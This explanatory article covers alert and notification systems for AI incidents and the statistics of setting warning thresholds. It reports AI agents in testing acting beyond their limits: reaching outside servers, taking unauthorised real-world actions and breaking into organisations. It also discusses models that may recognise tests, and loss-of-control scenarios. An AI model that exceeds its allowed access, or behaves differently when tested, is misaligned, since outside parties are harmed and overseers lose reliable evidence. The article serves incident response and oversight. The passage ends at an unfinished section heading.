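# Alerts and coordinated notification for AI incidents and dangerous capabilities

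## What an AI alert is and what it has to do

An AI alert is a warning about danger from an AI system, sent to named recipients when a condition stated in advance is met. This condition, called the trigger, combines a quantity or an event with a threshold, such as a test score above a certain mark or a single unexplained connection to an outside computer. The sender may be the company that built the system, an outside tester or a government body. The recipients are the people who can reduce the danger or who may be harmed by it. Like the warning systems run by flood services and public health agencies, an AI alert system has to work before anyone knows whether harm has occurred or will occur. Some of its warnings will therefore be wrong, but a system that waited for proof would send them too late to do much good.

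### One case from signal to stand-down

An invented case illustrates the steps. A developer is testing a new model as an agent, a program that carries out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. The test is supposed to stay inside a closed network, but at 02:10 on a Monday the network log records traffic from the agent to an unrelated payroll company's server. This log entry is the signal. An engineer finds it at 09:00 on Tuesday, so the detection lag, the time from the event to its discovery by the party responsible for the system, is almost 31 hours.

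The developer has a written rule that any contact between an agent under test and an outside system raises an alert. The event is the contact, and the threshold is one occurrence. The engineer has no way to tell on Tuesday morning whether the payroll company has been harmed, and does not need to know to raise the alert.

The same rule sets three alert levels. A level 1 alert stays within the developer. A level 2 alert goes to the outside party concerned and to a coordinator, a body that receives reports, sorts them and passes them to those who can act. A level 3 alert also goes to the government authority with emergency powers. Contact with an outside system is level 2 when the consequences are unknown, and the developer sends the notice at 15:00 on Tuesday. The notification lag, the time from discovery to notice, is six hours.

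The developer has already stopped the test, paused similar agents and preserved the logs. The payroll company is the defender, meaning the party that can reduce the danger once it knows about it. After receiving the alert, it searches its records, finds that the agent opened a file of login details, and replaces those details. The coordinator asks two other developers that use the same testing contractor to search their logs, and one finds similar traffic to a hospital's booking system. Because there is now a second case and it involves a hospital, the coordinator raises the alert to level 3, a step called escalation.

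By Friday both developers have accounted for all the traffic, neither the hospital nor the payroll company has found further access, and the contractor has repaired the fault. The coordinator stands the alert down by telling everyone who received the warning that the danger has passed, what the investigation found and which precautions they can lift. Without this last step, recipients keep guarding against a danger that is over, and nobody records whether the warning was right.

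An alert of this sort does not fit neatly into the established categories. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, held a workshop in May 2026. The slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish between the continuous exchange of safety knowledge, the formal report of an incident to a designated authority, and the response. The notice to the payroll company is formal and concerns one event, as a report does, but the company has no authority over anybody and gets the notice because it can change its passwords.

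### Incident, control incident, near-miss and capability alarm

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm or to a breach of its limits. The part about harm matches the usage of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The definition in the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), as reproduced by the research-news site beSpacific, covers any event where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of legally protected rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" when the danger is only potential. Including breaches of limits goes further than the OECD does and allows an incident to be recognised earlier. In the invented case, the incident began when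 the agent reached the payroll company's server, but anyone applying the OECD's test would have had to wait for news of the opened file before calling it an incident.

A control incident is a narrower category. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of advanced agents. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, they define a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to set the scope of the task or secure human oversight. The definition does not require harm. It also gives no figure for "significant", so an organisation that wants to use it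 as a trigger has to set its own threshold.

The agencies' own phrase is "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use in place of AI in their official documents. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order gives the new term the same scope as the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so an SI control incident need not involve a machine that surpasses people.

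"Uninstructed" is also a technical term, and it applies to an action only if neither the operator nor any adversary directed it. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent that reads the page carries them out (prompt injection), the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. They treat a model with a deliberately planted hidden weakness the same way. According to the National Law Review, their reasoning is that the computer system is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident, and the question is whether the agent itself departed from its task.

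In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that this leaves a blind spot for the affected organisations. His company sells security services to such organisations, but his objection has merit where warnings are concerned. The distinction between a hijacked agent and one that strayed unprompted is a poor basis for deciding whether to send an alert. At 09:00 on Tuesday the engineer cannot tell whether the agent had read a planted command, and the payroll company has to replace its passwords in either case. Contact with an outside system, which the log records, is a better trigger. The cause can be left to investigators, for whom the distinction is useful because a hidden attacker calls for a different search and a different repair from an agent that strayed on its own.

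The same US practices define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If a filter had blocked the agent's traffic to the payroll company, that would have been a near-miss. But people also use the word for any event that ended without harm. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, gives as its example of a near-miss a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran in July 2026. Agents took 19 unauthorised real-world actions across 10 of 122 test runs. Some of the actions involved real online projects and real people, though the investigators found no resulting harm. These figures are no guide to products on sale, because the institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see the most the agents could do. Under the US definition, a significant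 breach of limits is enough for a control incident, so at least some of the ten runs look like control incidents despite the lack of harm. If an organisation's rules require notice of incidents but only encourage notice of near-misses, its choice of word can determine whether anyone hears of the event.

The last of the four terms, a capability alarm, is an alert about what a model can do or may be able to do, and it does not require any misbehaviour. It usually follows a test and comes before any harm. Something close to one occurred in April 2026, when the developer Anthropic described its Mythos model as "far ahead" of others in cybersecurity. Gold (2026) reports in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that the company held the model back from public release, restricted it to approved organisations and briefed senior US officials on its abilities. Some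 of those who heard the warning were in a position to prepare.

### Two ways to be wrong

Any signal has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the danger is real and whether an alert goes out in time.

| | The danger is real | The danger is absent |
|---|---|---|
| **An alert goes out in time** | Justified alert: defenders can act | False alarm: recipients bear the cost of precautions for nothing |
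| **No alert, or one too late to help** | Miss: the harm arrives unannounced | Justified silence |

A late alert counts as a miss, just as no alert does. Gathering more evidence reduces the risk of a false alarm, but the longer it takes, the greater the risk of a miss.

Lowering the threshold for an alert reduces misses but increases false alarms. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a coordinator receives 1,000 signals in a year, of which 20 mark a real danger and 980 have a harmless explanation. It scores each signal from 0 to 100 for how alarming it looks and issues an alert if the score reaches the threshold. The dangerous signals tend to score higher, but the two groups overlap, because a harmless fault can look alarming and a serious event can begin with one routine line in a log. If 10 dangerous and 15 harmless signals reach a threshold of 80, there are 10 misses and 15 false alarms.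 If the threshold is lowered to 60, and 16 dangerous and 120 harmless signals reach it, misses fall to 4 and false alarms rise to 120.

Whatever numbers are chosen, lowering the threshold can't increase misses or reduce false alarms. *H(t)* is the share of real dangers that score at or above the threshold *t*, and *F(t)* is the share of harmless signals that do. The misses are then 20 × (1 − *H(t)*) and the false alarms 980 × *F(t)*. Every signal that passed the old threshold also passes a lower one, so neither *H* nor *F* can shrink as *t* falls. The rarer real danger is, the more false alarms are added for each miss avoided. Here harmless signals outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1, so a modest rise in *F* adds many false alarms, and the share of alerts that turn out right drops from 40% to about 12%. Only evidence that better separates dangerous signals from harmless ones can reduce both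 errors at once.

Even an alert about a real danger can lead to harmful overreaction if it gives recipients no idea of the extent of the danger. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns in its incident response framework that people who cannot tell how far an incident extends may suspend far more of a system than they need to.

### Why AI makes the choice hard

A flood service can set its warning level using decades of river readings, but there is almost no comparable data for AI disasters. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that expert forecasts of AI progress differ by orders of magnitude, and that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or below a set likelihood. Planners can misjudge even a familiar danger. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk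 register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations it prompted did not allow for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. Thresholds fixed in advance avoid part of this problem because they settle who acts and how without a forecast of when action will be needed. But Mengesha and colleagues add that parties can disagree about where a threshold lies or whether a model has crossed it, and that this disagreement can block action.

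AI capabilities and AI incidents can also both develop quickly. New abilities can appear abruptly from one model to the next, so a threshold that suited last year's systems may be too high or too low for this year's. Participants in a NIST workshop on incident response warned that automated attacks and agent failures may happen faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Most of such an incident would then take place during a delay like the 31 hours that passed in the invented case before anyone read the log.

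Unlike a river gauge, which stands in public view, the record of what an agent did in a test sits on the developer's computers. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, reports that Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations as early as April 2026, and that the company learned of it only in late July, when it audited its own tests. The victims were not a reliable source of warning either. Two of the organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing until the company told them, according to the SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Governments also test models, and the US centre for this had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but a Georgetown University analyst quoted by Gold doubts that it has the staff and computing power to do rigorous work on the developers'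 scale.

The parties best placed to act on a warning about a new kind of failure are often other developers with similar systems, or foreign governments, and these may be the sender's rivals. A useful warning reveals something about the sender's model, tests and mistakes, and a competitor may suspect that the sender is trying to slow it down. Even a recipient who believes the warning may be unable to act on it. Mengesha and colleagues rated how far various crisis scenarios depend on particular government capabilities. Some scenarios of lost control over an AI system required 12 of the 13 capabilities rated, with no substitute for any of the 12. This suggests that a coordinator with a perfect trigger for alerts could still be warning people who lack the means to respond, though the ratings are provisional, cover only 13 of the 65 capabilities listed, and are meant to be illustrative.

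In July 2025 the US research organisation RAND examined how ready governments and companies were for a "loss of control", in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI and the consequences may be catastrophic. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Developers' published safety frameworks lacked a consistent approach to escalation, and there was no consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control or on the best warning signs. Detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited outside checking. The RAND team recommended a shared definition of loss of control with criteria for detecting it, well-defined escalation protocols that developers rehearse, and channels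 for employees to disclose risks. It also advised governments to consider making reports of AI risks and incidents mandatory.

The need for alerts became pressing in 2026 because AI agents began to reach the systems of people uninvolved in the tests. By a Mitiga executive's count in TechRadar, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October in which agents in training or testing acted without authorisation, and about half involved an outside party.

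## How probable a danger must be before a warning pays

How low to set the threshold for an alert depends on what a miss and a false alarm each cost. Weather forecasters settle the matter with the cost-loss rule. Acting on a warning costs an amount *C*, whether or not the danger proves real. Doing nothing is free if the danger is absent, but if it is real, doing nothing brings a loss *L* that acting would have averted. When the danger has probability *p*, doing nothing therefore costs *pL* on average, and acting is the cheaper course when

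*C* < *pL*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*.

The cost-loss ratio, *C*/*L*, is the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* gives an example in which the ratio is 0.1, so the user should take the precaution whenever the forecast probability is above 10%.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on sorting alerts in security operations centres, gives another version of the rule. It sets the threshold at the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. The two versions agree if we count only what each error wastes. A false alarm wastes *C*, and a miss wastes *L* − *C* because catching the danger would have cost *C* anyway. These add up to *L*, so the threshold is again *C*/*L*.

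### A quiet notice and an emergency response

Suppose a coordinator hears that a developer's agent may have copied login details from several outside organisations. If it has, and nobody responds, the organisations will lose $3 million. A quiet notice asking them to check their logs and change their passwords costs $20,000. A full emergency response, which takes their systems offline while investigators search them, costs $1 million. Assume for now that either would prevent the entire loss. Compared with doing nothing, the notice is worth its cost if the probability that the agent copied the details is above 0.67% ($20,000 / $3 million). The emergency response is worth its cost if that probability is above 33% ($1 million / $3 million).

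About one in a hundred earlier reports of this kind proved real, so the coordinator starts from a prior probability of 1%. An automated monitor then flags the agent. The monitor flags 80% of agents that have copied login details (its hit rate) and 5% of agents that have not (its false-positive rate). Out of 10,000 such reports, 100 would be real, and the monitor would flag 80 of those and 495 of the other 9,900. Real cases therefore make up 80 of 575 flags, or 13.9%. That probability is high enough to justify the notice but far too low to justify the emergency response.

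The same calculation is quicker in odds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false-positive rate. Here the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the ratio is 80/5 = 16, so the new odds are 16 to 99. A search of the agent's working files might also find outside passwords. If the search has the same error rates as the monitor and its errors are independent of the monitor's, this finding raises the odds by another factor of 16, to 256 to 99. That is a probability of 72%, which makes the emergency response worthwhile too.

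On these figures, the notice was worth sending before the monitor flagged anything, because the 1% prior already exceeds the 0.67% threshold. The monitor could change that decision only if it did not flag anything, which would cut the probability to 0.21% and let the coordinator skip the notice.

A high hit rate alone does not make an indicator good. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against both unsafe and safe models, its likelihood ratio is 1, so the result does not change the odds that the model being tested is unsafe.

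### Two indicators with a common cause

The 72% figure holds only if the monitor and the file search make mistakes independently. Suppose both compare what the agent holds with the same list of outside passwords, and the developer has added dummy passwords to that list for practice runs. A harmless agent holding a dummy password will then set off both. If, among agents the monitor has already flagged, the file search flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 50% of the harmless ones, its likelihood ratio is 1.8 instead of 16, and the probability rises from 13.9% to only 22.5%. That is too low to justify the emergency response, but a coordinator who assumed independence would have launched it. If the file search simply duplicated the monitor, the probability would stay at 13.9%.

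The emergency response is worthwhile only if the file search flags fewer than about 29% of the harmless agents that the monitor flagged. A coordinator can estimate this share from the monitor's past false alarms, but not from the search's overall false-positive rate of 5%.

Test results from an AI system can have a common cause that river gauge readings lack. Kaur, who works at a security vendor's research lab, considers a model that recognises when it is being tested and follows the same policy in every test. Every result then depends on that policy, so no number of tests can yield more information about the model than the policy reveals, and ten reassuring results could be worth little more than one.

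### Responses that avert different losses

Under the assumption that the notice and the emergency response avert the same 300, the notice is the better choice at every probability, including 72%, because it costs 98 less. The 33% threshold is only the probability above which the emergency response beats doing nothing. A more expensive response is worth having only if it averts more than a cheaper one.

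Suppose, more realistically, that some organisations ignore the notice or act slowly, so that it averts only 100, while the emergency response still averts 300. The notice is now worth sending above a probability of 2/100, or 2%. The emergency response costs 98 more than the notice and averts 200 more, so it is the better choice above 98/200, or 49%. At 40%, the emergency response still beats doing nothing by 20 on average, but the notice does so by 38. With these thresholds, the 1% prior justifies silence, the monitor's flag justifies the notice, and two independent flags justify the emergency response.

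Even the best response may leave some of the harm in place. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, a medical paper, gives illustrative losses of 95 for an undetected disease, 15 for a detected and treated one, and 5 for needless treatment. The 15 consists of 5 for the treatment itself and 10 for harm that remains despite it. Treatment therefore averts 85 of the 95, and it is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 5/85, or 5.9%.

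Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, extend the rule to any number of alert levels and any number of outcomes. For each warning *a* and each outcome *x*, the forecaster writes down a loss

*L*(*a*, *x*) = *C*(*a*) + *R*(*a*) *D*(*x*).

Here *C*(*a*) is the cost of the precautions that the warning prompts and *D*(*x*) is the severity of the outcome. *R*(*a*) is the damage that those precautions fail to prevent, and it shrinks as the warning gets stronger. The forecaster weights each warning's possible losses by the probability of each outcome, given the available evidence, and issues the warning with the smallest total. With two warnings and two outcomes, this reduces to the cost-loss rule.

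Economou and colleagues tried the method on rainfall in the English county of Devon, using the British scale of green, yellow, amber and red warnings. Their hypothetical member of the public loses 100 if heavy rain arrives under a green warning. Under yellow, that person loses 4 to precautions, and heavy rain does 48 in damage. The figures are 12 and 22 under amber, and 25 and zero under red. If we reduce their four rainfall categories to the lightest and heaviest, yellow becomes the best choice when the probability of heavy rain reaches about 8%, amber at 31% and red at 59%. Red is better than green above 25%, but yellow or amber is better still until 59%.

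### Where on the scale an alarm should sound

Real monitors often produce a score instead of a yes or no. A smoke detector measures particles in the air, and its designer has to choose the reading at which the sprinklers come on. Let *P* be the prior probability of a fire, *T* the cost of running the sprinklers and *D* the damage they prevent. Let *f*(*t*) be the relative frequency of a reading *t* when there is a fire, and *g*(*t*) its relative frequency when there is none.

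If the designer raises the threshold slightly from *t*, the sprinklers no longer come on at that reading. This saves *T* in the harmless cases, which occur in proportion to (1 − *P*) *g*(*t*), and loses *D* − *T* in the real fires, which occur in proportion to *P* *f*(*t*). At the best threshold the saving and the loss are equal, which gives

*f*(*t*)/*g*(*t*) = (1 − *P*) / [*P* (*D*/*T* − 1)].

At this reading the probability of a fire is exactly *T*/*D*, so the formula is the cost-loss rule expressed in units of smoke. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) derives an equivalent condition for weather warnings from how fast the hit rate rises as forecasters tolerate more false alarms.

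For the coordinator, with *P* at 1% and either response averting 300, the right-hand side is 0.66 for the notice and 49.5 for the emergency response. Suppose the monitor's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless agents and on 2 for dangerous ones. The notice should go out at a score of 0.80 or higher, which catches 89% of the dangers and flags 21% of the harmless cases. The emergency response should start at a score of 2.95 or higher, which catches only 17% of the dangers but flags less than 0.2% of the harmless cases.

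The formula assumes that the danger is either present or absent, that a higher score always means the danger is more likely, and that the response prevents all the damage. It also assumes that there is one reading and one decision, and that the designer knows *P*, *D*, *T* and both curves. *P* is the hardest of these to know, so the table gives the average loss per report if the coordinator misjudges the prior odds by a factor of 20 and sets the threshold accordingly. If the coordinator never responded, the average loss would be 3.0 per report.

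| Coordinator's estimate of the odds | Average loss with the notice | Average loss with the emergency response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 20 times too low | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 20 times too high | 1.5 | 8.8 |

For the notice, underestimating the danger is a worse mistake than overestimating it. For the emergency response, overestimating the danger triples the loss, while underestimating it adds almost no loss because this monitor could seldom justify such a burdensome step anyway. Erring on the side of caution therefore makes sense only when the warning imposes little burden.

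### The value of waiting

The rule so far compares acting now with never acting. A coordinator can also wait for more evidence, which is sometimes best even when the probability is above the threshold. Suppose the probability is 40% and the file search will take another day. Launching the emergency response now brings an average net benefit of 0.40 × 300 − 100 = 20. Suppose instead that the coordinator waits and launches only if the search finds passwords. Out of 100 such cases, it would launch in 35, and the danger would be real in 32 of those. If the response works as well tomorrow as today, the average net benefit of waiting is 0.32 × 300 − 0.35 × 100 = 61.

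But whoever holds the stolen passwords may use them while the coordinator waits. If responding tomorrow can avert only an amount *A*, waiting is better than acting now when 0.32*A* − 35 exceeds 20, or when *A* is above 172. This is the case if the delay reduces the response's effect by less than about 43%.

Waiting for new evidence has no value when that evidence couldn't change the decision. After the monitor's flag the probability is 13.9%, and a file search that found nothing would lower it to 3.3%. That is still above the threshold for the notice, whether we set the threshold at 0.67% or 2%. The coordinator would send the notice whatever the search found, so it should do so at once and leave the decision about the emergency response open. A long series of such results raises a separate problem, because repeated testing can produce an alarm by chance.

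Waiting also makes sense only if clearer evidence will come. Grace (2021) discusses an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that it will not come for advanced AI. He compares the public to people in a room filling with smoke who tell each other it looks fine because they fear seeming panicky. They expect a fire alarm to make it respectable to leave. If no such alarm is coming, the time for an effective response runs out while the estimated probability hardly changes. The cost-loss rule partly solves this problem because it does not require an unmistakable signal. A coordinator can work out the latest time at which a response would still help, then act on whatever probability estimate it has at that point.

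### When nobody knows the probability

The coordinator's 1% came from a record of earlier reports. No such record exists for the gravest AI dangers, and testing is a weaker substitute than it might appear. Kaur notes that the rates at which models produce output useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are contested and largely unmeasured. If the two hypotheses are that a model produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, a test of 520 prompts with no harmful output multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. A prior of 1% would fall to 0.77%, still enough to justify the coordinator's original notice. *Removable Defects* (2026), a paper on when automated systems should escalate a decision, adds that a well-run system produces few catastrophes to learn from, so its designers have to take examples from history, simulation or other systems'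 failures.

The loss is uncertain as well. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to express developers' danger thresholds as expected harm, which is the number of attacks multiplied by their chance of success and the damage each does. For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they describe their other inputs as illustrative. For biological weapons, they judge the evidence too thin to support any number. Even the uncertainty in the cybercrime estimate greatly changes the probability at which the cost-loss rule justifies a response. If a $1 billion response would avert losses equal to 1% of the annual total, that probability is 20% on the central estimate, 10% at the top of the interval and 100% at the bottom.

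According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the developer xAI defines a catastrophic misuse event as one with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This definition specifies the size of the loss but not how probable it must be before anyone acts.

A coordinator without a trustworthy prior can instead calculate how low the prior would have to be for silence to be the better choice. With a likelihood ratio of 16 from the monitor, the original notice is worth sending unless the prior is below about 1 in 2,400. With two independent flags, the emergency response is better than doing nothing unless the prior is below about 1 in 500. People who can't agree on a prior may still agree that it is above the relevant threshold, and if they can't, they at least know that this is the point they disagree on.

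*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment* instead proposes escalating very uncertain cases even when they fall slightly below the threshold. This is sensible if escalation means that a person takes a closer look, because information is most useful near the threshold. It is harder to defend as a general margin for warnings, because the probability should already reflect the uncertainty. The margin then amounts to a lower threshold that nobody has justified by its consequences.

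### Very large losses

As *L* grows, *C*/*L* shrinks towards zero. If the danger were a loss of 10 million instead of 300, and the emergency response could avert all of it, the response would be worthwhile at a probability of 1 in 100,000. *Removable Defects* accepts that a detector must move "toward paranoia" as the stakes rise, and treats a system whose threshold cannot change with the stakes as badly built. But almost any odd log entry might meet a threshold of 1 in 100,000, and nobody can tell a probability of that size from one ten times smaller, so the organisations would be offline permanently.

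Part of the trouble comes from using the wrong quantity for *L*, which is the loss that acting averts and can be far smaller than the threatened loss. If the emergency response lowers the probability of the 10 million loss by only 1 in 10,000 when the danger is real, it averts 1,000 on average and the threshold is 10%. *C* is also easy to understate, because taking a hospital's systems offline can injure patients and frequent false alarms make recipients slower to respond to the next warning. A huge potential loss is a strong reason to send a notice or pay for a better test, but it supports an emergency response only if the additional loss averted, beyond what those steps would avert, outweighs the additional *C*.

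There is still a case for caution despite these replies, because minimising the average loss may be the wrong aim. Stephenson models 30 daily forecasts of a hazard that strikes on one day in 30, with precautions that cost a tenth of the loss. Forecasters minimise the average loss by warning on 8% of the harmless days, but to keep the total loss low in an unusually bad month, they should warn on 23% of them. But Stephenson also shows that forecasts tend to catch a smaller share of events as the events become more extreme, and that warnings must then become rarer than the events to beat doing nothing on average. An organisation that cares most about avoiding ruin has reason to accept more false alarms than the cost-loss rule allows, but it should say that avoiding ruin is its aim.

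### When the costs fall on someone else

The rule treats *C* and *L* as if one party bore both. In practice, a developer that warns others about its own agent bears the embarrassment and legal risk, while most of the benefit goes to the organisations it warns. Suppose the reputational harm to the developer is 20, and it would itself bear only 30 of the 300 loss. Its private threshold is 20/30, or 67%, a hundred times the 0.67% threshold that is best for everyone together. Conversely, an official who bears none of the cost of an emergency response but would be blamed for a disaster has reason to call for a response far too early.

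Economou and colleagues found the same divergence between a forecaster and the public, using hypothetical losses for both. When very little rain follows a red warning, their forecaster loses 70 in credibility, while a member of the public loses 25 in wasted precautions. When they applied both sets of losses to the same Devon forecasts, a red warning was justified at the three highest forecast levels under the public's losses but never under the forecaster's. The UK Met Office's own rule gave results closer to the forecaster's, with only one red warning in the winter of 2013–14.

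They recommend that agencies publish their losses and open them to challenge, and suggest tailoring warnings to recipients with different losses. For AI, a coordinator could send the same probability to a payroll company that can change its passwords in an hour and to a hospital that would have to cancel appointments, and let each apply its own ratio. This works only once the coordinator has the information. It would not make a developer whose private threshold is 67% report at a lower probability. That would require changing the developer's own costs, through a duty to report or protection from liability.

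### Thresholds fixed in advance

If people can adjust a threshold as they go, both self-interest and noise can distort it. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2021), in *Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction*, studied the noise in models that warn of financial crises. Modelers usually estimate the probability of a crisis and then search past data for the threshold that would have worked best. Sarlin and von Schweinitz propose choosing the threshold beforehand, from preferences alone. If a policymaker gives a missed crisis the weight *μ* and a false alarm the weight 1 − *μ*, the threshold is 1 − *μ*. A policymaker who minds a miss four times as much as a false alarm has *μ* = 0.8 and should act when the probability of a crisis is above 20%.

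They tested this on quarterly data from 28 countries, re-estimating the model each quarter from 2005 to 2009 with only the information available at the time. For *μ* = 0.8, the threshold tuned to past data varied between about 13% and 28%, with no systematic link to the occurrence of crises. Two governments with the same preferences and the same estimated risk could have received opposite advice because they asked in different quarters. The fixed threshold caught 117 of the 164 pre-crisis observations, against 104 for the tuned one, but raised 146 false alarms instead of 132. For Hong Kong, it would have signalled four quarters earlier than the tuned one.

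The fixed threshold wasn't better everywhere. It did slightly worse than the tuned one at *μ* = 0.5 and *μ* = 0.95, and in a second model, of currency crises, tuning did better over a wider range of preferences. In the test on the 28 countries, every method also did worse than the better of two crude policies, always warning and never warning. Pre-crisis periods made up 19% of the data on which Sarlin and von Schweinitz first estimated the model but 36% of the test period, so the estimated probabilities were badly off. Fixing the threshold keeps preferences steady but cannot correct a wrong probability. A coordinator can settle the costs of a notice and an emergency response years ahead, but it will have to revise its 1% prior whenever developers release agents that behave differently from earlier ones.

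## Raising an alert as evidence accumulates

The cost-loss rule sets a threshold for a single decision, but a monitor that runs every day could raise a false alarm on any day. If a daily check has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, and its errors on different days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%. On average, there will be between three and four a year.

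A developer can add up the evidence from daily checks and raise an alert when the total crosses a threshold. Making each check stricter would also limit false alarms, but to keep the chance of one to about 1% for the year, each daily check could raise a false alarm only once in 36,500 times. A check that strict would miss most dangers that never look dramatic on any single day, because thirty slightly worrying days in a row would count for no more than one.

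### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test, a method for choosing between two hypotheses as observations come in. Suppose a developer reviews an agent's test runs one after another and records whether the agent went beyond its task in each. The developer expects this in 1% of runs when all is well and wants an alert if the rate is 4%, accepting a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss.

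The developer keeps a score that starts at zero. The score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far are at a rate of 4% than at 1%. Likelihood ratios multiply, as they did when the coordinator combined the monitor with the file search, so their logarithms add:

- a run with an out-of-scope action adds ln(0.04/0.01) = 1.386
- a clean run adds ln(0.96/0.99), which subtracts 0.031.

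The two error rates set the bounds on the score. The developer raises an alert when the score reaches ln(0.90/0.01) = ln 90, or about 4.5. It concludes that nothing is wrong when the score falls to ln(0.10/0.99), or about −2.3. While the score is between the bounds, the developer reviews another run.

Three events bring the score to at most 4.16, which is too low to raise the alarm. Four events bring it to 5.55 before deductions for clean runs, so they raise the alarm if there have been at most 33 clean runs. With five events the limit is 79 clean runs, provided the score has not already hit the lower bound. With no events, the test ends after 75 clean runs.

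The upper bound limits false alarms because any series of results that reaches it is at least 90 times as probable when the true rate is 4% as when it is 1%. The series that end in an alarm have a combined probability of 90% when the rate is 4%, so their combined probability when the rate is 1% is at most a ninetieth of that, or 1%.

The test also saves time. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would require the developer to review about 290 runs and raise the alarm at eight events. By Wald's approximation, the sequential test takes an average of about 147 runs if the rate is 4% and 134 if it is 1%.

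If the prior probability of a problem is 1%, an alarm from this test at a likelihood ratio of 90 raises it to only 48%, not 99%. With the choice of 4%, the score drifts upwards only if the true rate is above about 2.2%, so an agent that strays in 2% of runs, twice as often as it should, will usually pass.

### A change at an unknown moment

Wald's test assumes that the rate stays constant, but an agent may behave well for months and then change after an update. If the developer removed the lower bound and kept updating the score, 1,000 runs before the change would lower it to about −17. After the rate rose to 4%, the score would need about 800 more runs on average to reach the alarm bound.

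The CUSUM (cumulative sum) method, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, prevents this by never letting the score fall below zero:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*)).

Here *x*(*t*) is the amount that run *t* adds to or subtracts from *S*, and the alarm goes off when *S* reaches a bound *h*. A long record of good results therefore can't offset later bad ones and hide a deterioration.

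A monitor that runs indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm, so its designer needs to know how often that will happen. The average run length to false alarm is the average number of observations before an alarm when nothing is wrong. The detection delay is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. With the same steps as before and *h* at 4.5, the average run length is roughly 9,000 runs and the average delay is about 160. A developer that reviews 100 runs a day would have a false alarm about every three months and would notice a change within a day or two. Raising *h* by 1.386, the value of one event, roughly quadruples the average run length and adds only about 54 runs to the delay.

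A monitor with a long average time to a false alarm can still raise one almost immediately in most runs. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, constructs a rule that usually raises the alarm on the first observation and otherwise waits an extremely long time. If it alarms immediately 99 times in 100 and runs for a million observations the other time, its average run length is about 10,000. An operator that needs few false alarms in the first month should therefore set a limit on the probability of a false alarm in that month.

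The delay of 160 runs also holds only if someone reviews every run, and deciding whether an action was out of scope can take a person's time. If the developer reviews one run in every 100, a change just after a review goes unseen for the next 99 runs. Cao proves that no schedule based only on the results of past reviews can avoid a wait roughly this long. A monitor can shorten the wait by tracking something that can be measured without a reviewer, such as the kinds of input a model receives, and triggering intensive review when it changes.

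A shift in a model's inputs is a reason to look more closely, but poor evidence of harm. When Cao applied a California income-prediction model to two other places with comparable input shifts, its error fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, DC, and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Harmless shifts also used up reviewers' time, because they led the monitor to request nearly every label.

### Tests that stay valid whenever someone looks

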